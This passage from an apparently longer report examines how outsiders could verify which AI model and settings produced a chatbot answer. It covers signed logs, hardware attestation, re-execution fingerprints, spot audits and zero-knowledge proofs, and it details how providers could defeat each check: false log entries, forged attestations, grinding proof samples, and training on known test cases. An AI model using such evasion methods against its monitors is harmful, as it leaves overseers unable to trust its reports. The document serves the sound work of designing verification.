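The records that would be hardest to rewrite thus currently contain the least information about hosted models. The main obstacles are collecting accurate information from thousands of AI servers and, possibly, companies' reluctance to commit themselves in public. The software would take far less work. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, added a tamper-evident log to a server that hands out encryption keys by changing about 250 lines of code.

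### Intact entries can be false

Suppose a provider lowers a model's reasoning effort to medium on March 4 but logs it as high. The entry gets a valid signature and a place in the tree, and five honest witnesses sign the root. In June, anyone can prove that nobody has altered the entry since March, even though it was false when the provider wrote it.

A log can prove that an entry hasn't changed, but not that the entry was true. Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it. Witnesses don't help with this, since they never check the content of entries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that a blockchain entry recording that a certain model gave a certain answer does little to show that the answer is trustworthy, and that adding a hash of the model's weights doesn't help much.

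Output records have the same weakness. The patient's receipt proves that the company linked her answer to a particular version record, but the company's software might have chosen the wrong record. If Anthropic had been issuing receipts in August 2025, the receipts for misrouted requests could have named the standard configuration without anyone at the company intending to deceive.

The company can also leave statements out of the record. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers may refuse to register some of their statements, and they advise people not to accept a statement without a receipt. This works when people receive the statement directly, as they would with an output record, but not when the company changes a safety filter and nobody outside has heard of the change.

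False entries are easier to detect in Certificate Transparency logs than they would be in AI logs. Google could recognize a false certificate for google.com when one appeared in the logs, because it knew which certificates it had ordered. But if an AI company logs a false hash for its system prompt, usually nobody outside the company knows the correct hash.

A log would still make lying harder. To lie about its configuration in March, a company would have to sign a false entry that month, before it knew which answers would matter. Without a log, it could wait until a patient sued and then decide what to say. An employee, an internal deployment record or a leaked prompt could later contradict the signed entry, and the company couldn't deny having made it.

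Outside monitoring could also expose some false or missing entries. If logprob tracking detects a change at an endpoint on a day with no log entry, the provider would need to explain the discrepancy. Chauvin and colleagues could have checked the dates of their 37 suspected changes against such a log instead of asking the providers. But monitoring detects only changes that affect responses to the test prompts, and a company could blame a mismatch on new hardware. Showing that an entry was true requires evidence about the computation, either from the hardware that ran the model or from a cryptographic proof.

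## Can hardware vouch for what ran?

A provider can enter a false hash even in a properly run log, so anyone checking the log needs evidence from the machines that ran the model. Some processors can provide this evidence using a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. These processors can issue an *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of what software the TEE loaded.

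The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the rest of the machine doesn't have. The AI company's engineers can start or stop a program in the TEE, but they can't read its data or alter it while it runs. An LLM usually needs two TEEs, because a central processor from a company like Intel runs the serving software while a graphics chip (GPU) does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA has offered a matching protected mode on its GPUs since the H100.

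### How a server identifies its software

Suppose a hospital wants to check a server before sending it patients' questions.

1. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the code it loads. This hash is called the *measurement*.
2. The hospital's computer sends the server a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key that the hardware protects.
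4. The hospital's computer uses the chip maker's certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks the nonce and compares the measurement with a published value, for instance one from a public log.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

Without the nonce, a company could save the statement from an honest server and replay it later from a different one.

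The hospital also has to be sure that its questions go to the server it just checked. The software in the TEE therefore creates its own encryption key, and the attestation covers that key too. Only software inside the TEE can decrypt what the hospital encrypts with that key.

The measurement covers only the software that starts first, so that software has to check whatever loads next. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a design in which the startup code verifies the disk, and the serving program then verifies the hash of the model's weights. They want the serving program to be open source, because a matching hash for the program is useful only if somebody has read the code and knows what it does. The weights can stay secret, because customers can tell that a closed model's weights haven't changed if its name always goes with the same hash.

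### From the code to a single reply

Duddu and He extend the chain to individual replies. They designed their system for people who want a model to answer questions about each other's private documents, but its attestations come close to a complete output record. Three of them matter here:

σ_model = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

σ_input = Sign(Hash(input), nonce)

σ_reply = Sign(Hash(system prompt, σ_input, σ_model, reply), nonce)

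The third contains the first two, so nobody can later swap in different weights or a different question without invalidating it. If a patient saves σ_reply along with her question and the answer, a court can check that this model gave this answer under this system prompt. To check a secret system prompt, the court would need a commitment that the provider published earlier.

Attestation would fix a weakness of ordinary receipts, which can list the wrong configuration when a request is misrouted. The server that generates the answer also signs it, so a misrouted answer would carry the hashes of the server that actually produced it. This would reveal the error only if the hashes covered the setting that differed.

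The formula for σ_reply does not include the temperature or the reasoning effort. The measured code could fix these settings, or the provider could add them to the signed data. Duddu and He attest two filter models separately. One checks each reply for private information, and the other rewrites the reply if necessary. A provider could attest its safety filters in the same way.

Signing adds very little work. Hashing the weights took about a minute, and the server needs to do it only once, at startup. Measuring and signing added less than 0.2% to the running time when one hardware signature covered a batch of results, and less than 0.02% when the TEE signed with its own key, which the hardware had attested once. But these tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single H100, and a large provider would have to coordinate the hashing and signing across thousands of servers.

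### Apple's public log of server software

Apple introduced a large system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request, it sends the request to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts the request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log. A server running unlisted software therefore can't read the request.

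The log is tamper-evident and contains measurements of all the code that runs on these servers. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Outsiders may therefore have to wait almost three months to inspect software that is already in use. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits called the design far better than many existing ones.

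The log's coverage beyond code is less clear. Apple protects model files against tampering in the same way as code. This protection wouldn't stop Apple from installing a new model it had approved, and Apple does not promise in its description that the log identifies the weights or any system prompt. An outsider can't conclude from that description alone that a change of model or prompt would appear in the log.

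Apple built the system for privacy, which makes it a poor source of output records. The servers delete each request after replying, so a patient would have only what her phone had saved. Even a saved attestation would show only which software the server was running, unless the server had also signed her answer.

### Carrying an audit over to the product

Attestation could also help auditors like METR, which had no way to confirm that customers got the weights it had tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the audit in a TEE. The auditor loads encrypted test questions, and the company loads encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The company never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

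When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads the weights and compares their hash with the one from the audit. If the hashes differ, it stops. Otherwise, it sends the customer each reply with a signed statement that links the model, question, reply and audit score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had been audited.

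This ties the audit to the weights, but a company could still change other parts of the system. If it added a system prompt after the audit, the weights' hash would stay the same. The customer would also have to check that the rest of the configuration matched what was audited.

For their prototype, the researchers used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU, and ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model at 16-bit precision on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of ordinary processors without a TEE.)

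The compressed model also answered fewer exam questions correctly, 51.4% against 58.9%. The gap matters because the proposal lets a company audit a compressed copy and deploy the original, and a TEE can prove that the copy came from the original but not that the two behave alike.

### The cost on current GPUs

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) with GPUs add much less overhead. The table shows how much throughput (tokens per second per server) providers would lose by switching on the protected mode.

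| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | One H100 | Llama 3 8B | 15% with one request at a time, 3% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

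In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report larger losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. They also find customers waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. Qwen reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in protected mode and about 40 without it, so a provider that tested only light traffic might buy too few GPUs.

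Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain why results vary so much. The central processor sends commands to the GPU, and each command took 15.7 microseconds in protected mode instead of 3.45. In one test, each step of generating text needed about 181 commands. Protected mode made the step 2.4 times slower when the commands were sent one by one, but only 4% slower when the software bundled them together. Standard serving software without such fixes lost 30% to 40% of its performance.

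Wang and colleagues did not look for the cause of their losses, but unsuitable software could explain part of them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures, though they also published the bad results. A provider that needs 100 GPUs would have to buy about three more to make up for a 3% loss, and about 20 more for a 17% loss. Three more GPUs are a small expense for verifiable records, but needing 20 more could be a serious objection for a company already short of chips.

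Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier. Providers have to buy suitable hardware, offer attestations and let someone verify their serving software. A company that treats this software as a trade secret might refuse, although it could let an inspector examine the code in private and publish only the hash.

### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation still requires trust. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that it makes customers rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware (the software built into the chip), and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. Song proposes cryptographic proofs that don't require trusting a chip maker.

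With most AI companies, this is still an improvement, because NVIDIA and Intel have less reason than the provider to hide a change to a chatbot. It helps less when the provider also makes the chips. Apple designed the chips in its original Private Cloud Compute servers, so relying on that hardware to verify Apple's software still means trusting Apple.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centers for its most demanding tasks. These servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or hacked vendor shouldn't be able to fake it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed open-source host software, which outsiders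 can inspect. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that people can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but the weights and test questions would leak if any one of the TEEs failed.

Researchers have also shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. In October 2025, a team published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from a server and used them to forge attestations that passed the normal checks. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their products' protections.

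That answer makes sense for a hospital that rents a server and trusts the data center's guards. It is less reassuring when the AI company itself is under suspicion, because the company may control the building. To cheat, though, the company would have to attack its own hardware and involve employees who might talk. Even if a determined company could defeat attestation, the method could still expose many silent changes, because a company won't try to hide accidental changes it hasn't noticed.

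Apple plans for physical attacks. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each of its own servers, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive. For Google's data centers, it keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware. Apple (2026) also published a management report on its controls over setting up these servers in the year to April 2026. Whether the hardware can be trusted thus depends partly on ordinary inspections and paperwork.

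Song points out that attestation based on confidential-computing GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google has built a protected service around TPUs, Private AI Compute, but in that service Google makes the chips, runs the servers and supplies the model. Uneven coverage would matter for a company like Anthropic, which serves Claude on several kinds of chip. If Anthropic had attested only its GPU servers in August 2025, customers would have had no attestation from the TPU servers that were inserting Thai words into English answers.

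### What a valid attestation can miss

A program's measurement can stay the same while the data it loads changes. For example, if the serving software reads its system prompt from a database every morning, someone can edit the database and give the chatbot new instructions without changing the program's hash. Weights can change in this way too. Trail of Bits has demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the software loads them.

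The measured program can fix this by hashing everything it loads and either including the hashes in the attestation or rejecting any file that isn't on an approved list. The list works for weights and prompts, which change only when the company changes them. Search results and stored memories differ with every request, so the program has to hash them for each reply.

Even a complete set of hashes doesn't reveal what the software does. Camargo describes a hypothetical chatbot that pushes a political message harder on users it classifies as receptive. Every user would get an attestation with the same valid program hash, and only someone who read the code would discover that the chatbot treats users differently.

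Attestation also can't show that the software works correctly. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround, which exposed its sampling bug. The removal would have changed the hash of the serving code, and that could have given investigators a date to start from. But the servers would still have issued valid attestations for the faulty code.

Some of the software that shapes an answer never runs on the attested server. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in 2026 was in Claude Code, which prepares requests before the model receives them. An attestation from the model's server would have correctly shown that the weights were unchanged. The hash of the input would have matched the shortened conversation, so a programmer would have had to compare it with a hash of the full conversation to notice the missing reasoning.

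## Can a provider prove which model produced an output?

Attestation requires trusting the chip's maker. The simplest way to check the computation itself, without that trust, is to run it again. Suppose a patient complains about a chatbot's advice on painkillers, and a trusted auditor has a copy of the model's weights. The provider gives the auditor the system prompt and settings, and the auditor runs the model on the same input to see whether it produces the same answer.

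### Running the request again

An honest provider would often fail this test if the two answers had to match word for word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same request 1,000 times on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Even at a temperature of zero, the model gave 80 different replies because of rounding. The auditor therefore has to distinguish harmless rounding from a real change.

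It helps if the auditor feeds the provider's finished reply into its own copy of the model rather than having the copy write a new reply. The auditor then checks what the model computes at each position, given the provider's tokens up to that point, so one different token can't throw off everything after it. This is also often three to five times faster than generating a reply, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

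In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each reply. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Rounding mostly disturbs the small numbers, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. It packs them into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full lists would need.

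Computers store these numbers in a form like 6.2 × 10³, with an exponent (here 3) and leading digits. The auditor recomputes the 128 numbers and counts how many have a different exponent. The provider fails if more than 38 do, or if the leading digits of the remaining numbers differ too much. When the provider was honest but used different chips or software, Ong and colleagues found at most 28 mismatches. A short hidden prompt telling the model to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, and it also caught providers that used 16-bit arithmetic when the auditor expected 32-bit.

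Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect minor prompt edits and light retraining to be difficult to detect too. More seriously, the fingerprint shows only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run the expensive model over it once to make the fingerprint.

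DiFR addresses this by checking how the provider chose each token. A starting number, called the *seed*, determines all the random numbers used in sampling. If the auditor knows the seed, the provider has almost no freedom in choosing tokens. Most serving software multiplies a random number for each token by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. In the earlier example, "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the totals at a temperature of 1 are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model should answer "Yes".

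If the provider's reply says "No" instead, the auditor records a gap of 0.4. In general, the gap is

D = (zₐ + T·gₐ) − (zₚ + T·gₚ)

where *z* is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature. The subscript *a* marks the token the auditor expected, and *p* the one the provider returned. Honest rounding can only reverse near-ties, so it produces few gaps, and those are small. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests.

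Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Subtler changes took more text, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the provider compressed only the KV cache (the model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the auditor couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 from the average gap if it had to accept replies from two kinds of GPU. Giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this, as did using the same hardware as the provider.

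Karvonen and colleagues also tested a variant that compares compressed activations from inside the model, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but it can't check how the tokens were sampled.

Companies can also use these checks on their own servers. In Llama 3.1 8B, DiFR detected a simulated bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens. Anthropic's 2025 sampling bug sometimes dropped the most probable token, which would have produced large gaps, so a routine check like this might have found it much sooner.

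Anyone can already apply DiFR to an open-weight model by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. For a closed model, the auditor needs the weights, the seed, the system prompt and any hidden reasoning. A company might give all this to a government institute, but won't release it to the public.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Another option is to remove the rounding differences. *Batch-invariant* software does the additions for each request in the same order no matter which other requests are in the batch. The same model, software and type of chip then produce identical results, so the auditor can check whether the two sets of numbers are equal. One reply could expose a change that DiFR might need thousands of tokens to detect.

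This would make output records much more useful. If a record contained the version, the full input and the seed, an inspector with the weights could reproduce the answer exactly, but only on the same kind of chip with the same software. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services often use several types of GPU and custom software.

Repeatable arithmetic can also be slow. Song cites a slowdown of 58% to 98% for the library behind Verde, another verification system. That library is not the batch-invariant software described above, so the figure shows only that the slowdown can be large. Keeping rounding errors small slows a server much less than eliminating them. When Song made a server keep its partial sums and final scores at 32-bit precision, throughput fell by only 1.2% to 2.7%.

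### Spot checks on a closed model

In February 2026, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, proposed a way to audit a provider that keeps its weights secret. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model, which serves as the reference.
2. With every reply, it sends a commitment to the scores behind each token. It keeps the underlying data, about 1 KB per token for the largest open-weight models, and can delete them after a set period.
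3. An auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. Once the reply and its commitment have arrived, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The provider proves how far the committed scores are from the reference model's scores for the same tokens.

This order stops the provider from running only the audited requests on the right model.

Guo and colleagues measure the difference at each token with the total variation distance. For Llama 3 70B at the advertised 16-bit precision, this distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. The share was 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% with the smaller Llama 3 8B as a substitute.

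These differences are clear over thousands of replies, but a single reply often contains too few unusual tokens to be conclusive. With a limit strict enough to keep the estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000, the test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies made with 8-bit arithmetic, and between 42% and 99% of replies from a substitute model.

Even a low detection rate can be enough if the auditor keeps going. If a provider cheats on a share *α* of requests, and each audit of a dishonest reply catches it with probability *d*, the chance of at least one detection in *N* audits is

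P = 1 − (1 − αd)ᴺ

The table shows this probability for a provider that uses 8-bit arithmetic (*d* = 1%) or a substitute model (*d* = 42%).

| Audits | 8-bit on 10% of requests | Substitute on 10% of requests | 8-bit on 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

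The formula doesn't include the provider's total traffic, so an auditor needs 3,000 audits to be 95% sure of catching the first kind of cheating whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

One detection could be a false alarm, so Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting the provider only after four or more detections in one day. An honest provider would then almost never fail. A provider using 8-bit arithmetic on a tenth of its requests would have about a 35% chance of failing each day, and would almost certainly fail within a month. However, the false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested only thousands of honest replies and saw no false alarms.

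Recording the scores reduced providers' throughput by at most about 1%, but the proofs still need work. In the prototype, the reference model ran in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, which took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary GPU inference. That is practical for a few thousand requests a day, but the environment still requires trust in the chip maker. Guo and colleagues considered only providers that cheat to save money or to bill for more tokens, and did not test whether an audit would reveal a hidden instruction to promote a product.

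IMMACULATE suits an oversight body that wants to know whether a company generally serves the model it advertises. It would help the patient much less, because if the provider had used 8-bit arithmetic for her answer, an audit of that one reply would probably miss it.

### Checking a few paths through the network

Another way to save effort is to check only part of the computation behind each reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks random paths through the network.

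A neural network calculates in layers, and each number in a layer depends on numbers in the layer before:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here the *a* values are the intermediate results, the *w* values are weights, and *φ* is a simple fixed function. The provider puts all the intermediate results for a reply into a Merkle tree and sends the client the root. The client randomly picks a number in the output layer and asks for it, along with the numbers that feed into it. The client checks the equation, then picks one of those inputs and checks it the same way, continuing back to the original question. In a network with 30 layers, this takes about 30 checks.

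Anchuri and colleagues found that checking individual numbers at random wasn't enough. When they compared two models that gave different answers, the inconsistencies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a check in the early layers would pass. A path always includes the late layers, and it connects the answer to the client's actual question.

This reduces the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, the test caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the real model. Several attempts to forge the intermediate results also failed. But the method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, since a cleverer forgery might work and a slightly compressed model might behave too much like the original to be caught.

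It also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate results. This is harmless for an open-weight model, but a company like OpenAI would probably object, especially since clients could learn more with each check. IMMACULATE's design keeps the weights hidden, though so far only with trusted hardware.

The same paper describes a check that needs less computation, for cases where two servers run the same request and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the client can look for the first step on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The client then has to check only that step. This could work for Llama, which many companies host, but it doesn't help when one company controls every copy of a model.

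### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an outsider that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model's weights or relying on special hardware.

1. The provider commits to its weights.
2. It runs the model and writes every step as an equation, such as 3 × 4 = 12. Subtracting one side from the other gives an error *e*, which is zero if the step is correct.
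3. It commits to all the intermediate results.
4. Only then does it receive a random number *r*. It must show that e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0.
5. It hides the values it reveals by mixing them with random numbers, so the client learns that the sum is zero but not what went into it.

If every step is correct, the sum in step 4 is zero for any *r*. If any step is wrong, the sum is a polynomial that can be zero for at most *n* − 1 values of *r*. With a trillion steps and 2¹⁹² possible values of *r*, the chance that a random *r* makes the sum zero despite an error is less than one in 2¹⁵⁰, so the client can check all the steps with one random number.

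The provider can compute *r* by hashing the commitments, instead of having the client choose it, and can't predict the hash before making the commitments. Anyone, including a court, can check the finished proof later.

For years, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. That is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, and a prover could handle the finished reply in one pass. Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system he knows of, needs about 71 to 93 times the GPU time that an ordinary server takes to process a text in one pass.

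The other obstacle is that the equations need exact integers, while real models round at every step. Earlier systems therefore prove the calculations of an imitation of the model that uses only integers. In one recent system that Song cites, the imitation chose the same token as the ordinary 32-bit model only about 85% of the time. If the model that customers use writes "Yes" and the imitation writes "No", an honest provider can't prove its own answer. These failures could also leak secrets, because whether a proof fails depends on the model's hidden calculations.

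### FlashProve-Next

In November 2026, Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next, the most ambitious attempt so far to solve both problems for closed models. It leaves the provider's serving software almost unchanged. The provider first publishes one commitment that covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. While the model answers, the software records intermediate results, and the provider commits to them afterwards. A hash of this second commitment then selects a random sample of the calculations, and the provider proves only those.

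Each sampled calculation starts from the inputs the real server recorded, so rounding errors can't build up from one step to the next. The proof then allows for the rounding the chip could have caused in that step, so it doesn't need an integer imitation. In the earlier example, rounding turned an exact sum of 100.8 into either 100 or 101, and a tolerance of 1 would accept both.

The tolerance has to suit the provider's software. With a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, 75% of the results that Song tested in two types of layer fell outside the tolerance, even though they were computed honestly. Requiring 32-bit partial sums fixed this. In a later test on five models, none of about 1.85 million honest calculations failed.

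The table shows the full replies that Song has proved.

| Model | Samples | GPU time for the proof | Total time | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, stronger setting, older GPU | 315 | 3,752 s | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, weaker setting | 153 | 450 s | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, development test | 6 | 160 s | 273 s | 7.2 s |

Song also reports a verification time of about 10 milliseconds for a small test calculation. Verifying a full reply took 10.8 seconds, which is still fast enough for a journalist or a court with an ordinary computer.

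Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots. The faster of its two proofs took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Proving every reply would be extremely expensive, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of them, which would roughly double the provider's computing costs. In a test with fewer samples, the verifier accepted an honest reply and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, which included using 4-bit weights, skipping layers and altering the system prompt.

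A provider might not need to generate a proof until someone disputes an answer. FlashProve-Next proves that the provider *has* a valid calculation from the question to the answer, not that a particular chip performed it that day. If the provider kept the weights, the full input and the secret sampling key, it could in principle redo the calculation months later. The patient's output record would include a signed statement naming the model, and the proof would test whether that model could have produced the answer.

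### Why 104 samples?

By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation is wrong. If a provider skips exactly half, each random sample has a 50% chance of landing on a part the provider did properly, so *k* samples all miss the cheating with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

Twenty samples would all miss the skipped parts only about once in a million tries, but the provider can try a million times. The samples depend on a hash of its commitment, so it can change a random number in the commitment, get a new set of samples, and repeat this in private until none of them lands on a skipped part.

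Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of success to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This requires

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰

so *k* must be at least 104. Other parts of the proof can also fail, and leaving room for them raises the number to 105.

FlashProve-Next takes 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools. One pool covers reading the input, another covers generating the answer, and the third covers choosing tokens. Without separate pools, a provider could cheat on short answers to long questions. If the input has 10,000 tokens and the answer 500, generating the answer is only about 5% of the computation, so a cheap model could write all of it without coming near the 50% threshold.

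In the weaker setting, the client or an auditor reveals an unpredictable number after the provider has committed, so the provider has far fewer chances to retry. Song assumes 2³⁰ attempts and accepts an error of 2⁻²⁰, which takes 51 samples per pool.

With a 50% threshold, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each pool, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and its proofs would still pass. Song argues that this rarely matters because common ways of saving money affect almost all of the computation. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, all of the computation for that reply is wrong. Mixing two models within one reply would require keeping both loaded and would save less than half the cost.

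This argument is reasonable for a provider that wants to save money, but not for one that wants to change what an answer says. Changing a single word, such as the number of tablets in the painkiller answer, affects far less than half of the tokens. Song explicitly excludes this kind of tampering. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs, and would still allow a one-word change.

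Hidden prompts are better protected. The proof directly checks the committed system prompt and reasoning setting, so a provider can't quietly replace them in some replies. The current version doesn't cover separate models that filter or summarize the answer, though Song says they could have their own commitments.

The system is also unfinished. Song has not finished proving that the faster version hides everything it should. Proofs of full replies from closed models with 30 billion or more parameters are still a goal, and Song has not tested the rounding limits on Google's or Amazon's AI chips.

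### A valid certificate for a bad model

Even a perfect proof of which model wrote an answer doesn't show whether the model is any good. A provider could prove in zero knowledge that its model passes an auditor's test, and then prove that each answer came from the certified model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can pass such a test with a terrible model, even if all the cryptography works.

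Suppose an insurance company wants to deny as many claims as it can, and an auditor requires its model to decide at least 95% of a set of test cases correctly. If the company sees the test cases before it commits to a model, it can include them in the training data with the right answers and surround each one with almost identical cases labeled "deny". A model trained on this data learns to get the test cases right and deny nearly all other claims.

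The company can truthfully prove that it trained the model on those data, that the model passes the test, and that customers get that model. In the researchers' experiments, models built with forged data scored over 99% on the auditor's cases but could score below 30% on new cases of the same kind. Common statistical tests didn't expose the forged data, because the company could add more copies of the test cases until the two datasets looked alike.

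The proof establishes how the model performed on one set of cases. To conclude anything about other cases, the auditor must assume that the provider didn't know the test cases when it chose the model. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of these schemes don't specify when the provider learns the test cases, or suggest using public datasets, which the provider could study in advance.

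Most of the experiments used decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, and some preliminary tests used neural networks. The researchers did not try the attack on a large language model, but a regulator that certified a chatbot on a public benchmark would make the same assumption.

Their repair is to change the order. The provider commits to its model first, the auditor then draws new test cases at random, and the provider proves the result on those. With *n* cases and a margin *δ*, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than *δ* is at most

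2e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.07%. If the measured error rate is 7%, the auditor can be very confident that the true rate is at most 9%, provided customers' cases resemble the test cases.

The repair doesn't work for every property. *Differential privacy* means training a model with added noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. A provider can weaken this protection by copying someone's record many times, and the proof that it followed the training procedure will still be valid. Fresh test cases don't help, because the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would prevent duplicates, but they leave the design of an efficient system to future work.

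Frequent updates add to the work of certification. Each new model needs a new commitment. It also needs new test cases, because the provider has seen the old ones. A company that changed its model every week would need 520,000 new cases a year to keep the same margin.

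## What records does the law require?

None of the main AI rules in the EU and the United States requires a company to keep a tamper-evident record of a general chatbot's versions, or to tell users which configuration produced an answer. The rules require other records, mostly for sensitive uses of AI or for catastrophic risks. The table shows these requirements as of December 2026.

| Regime | What companies must record | What triggers a new assessment or notice | Who can see the records | Tamper-evident? |
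|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Automatic logs and technical documentation | A "substantial modification" | Authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Technical documentation, plus risk reports for the most powerful models | Changes that make either one out of date | The EU's AI Office, and in part companies that build on the model | No |
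| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Transparency reports and, for large developers, a safety framework | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public, with redactions | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | The same as California | The public and a state office | No |
| US voluntary testing framework (June 2026) | Not public | The release of a top model | The federal government | Not public |
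| US rules for medical devices | A plan for future changes and tests of each one | A significant change outside the plan | The Food and Drug Administration | Partly |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the most detailed records, but only for *high-risk* systems. These include software that sorts job applications or assesses people's credit, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider states, so a general chatbot normally isn't high-risk, even though people ask it medical questions.

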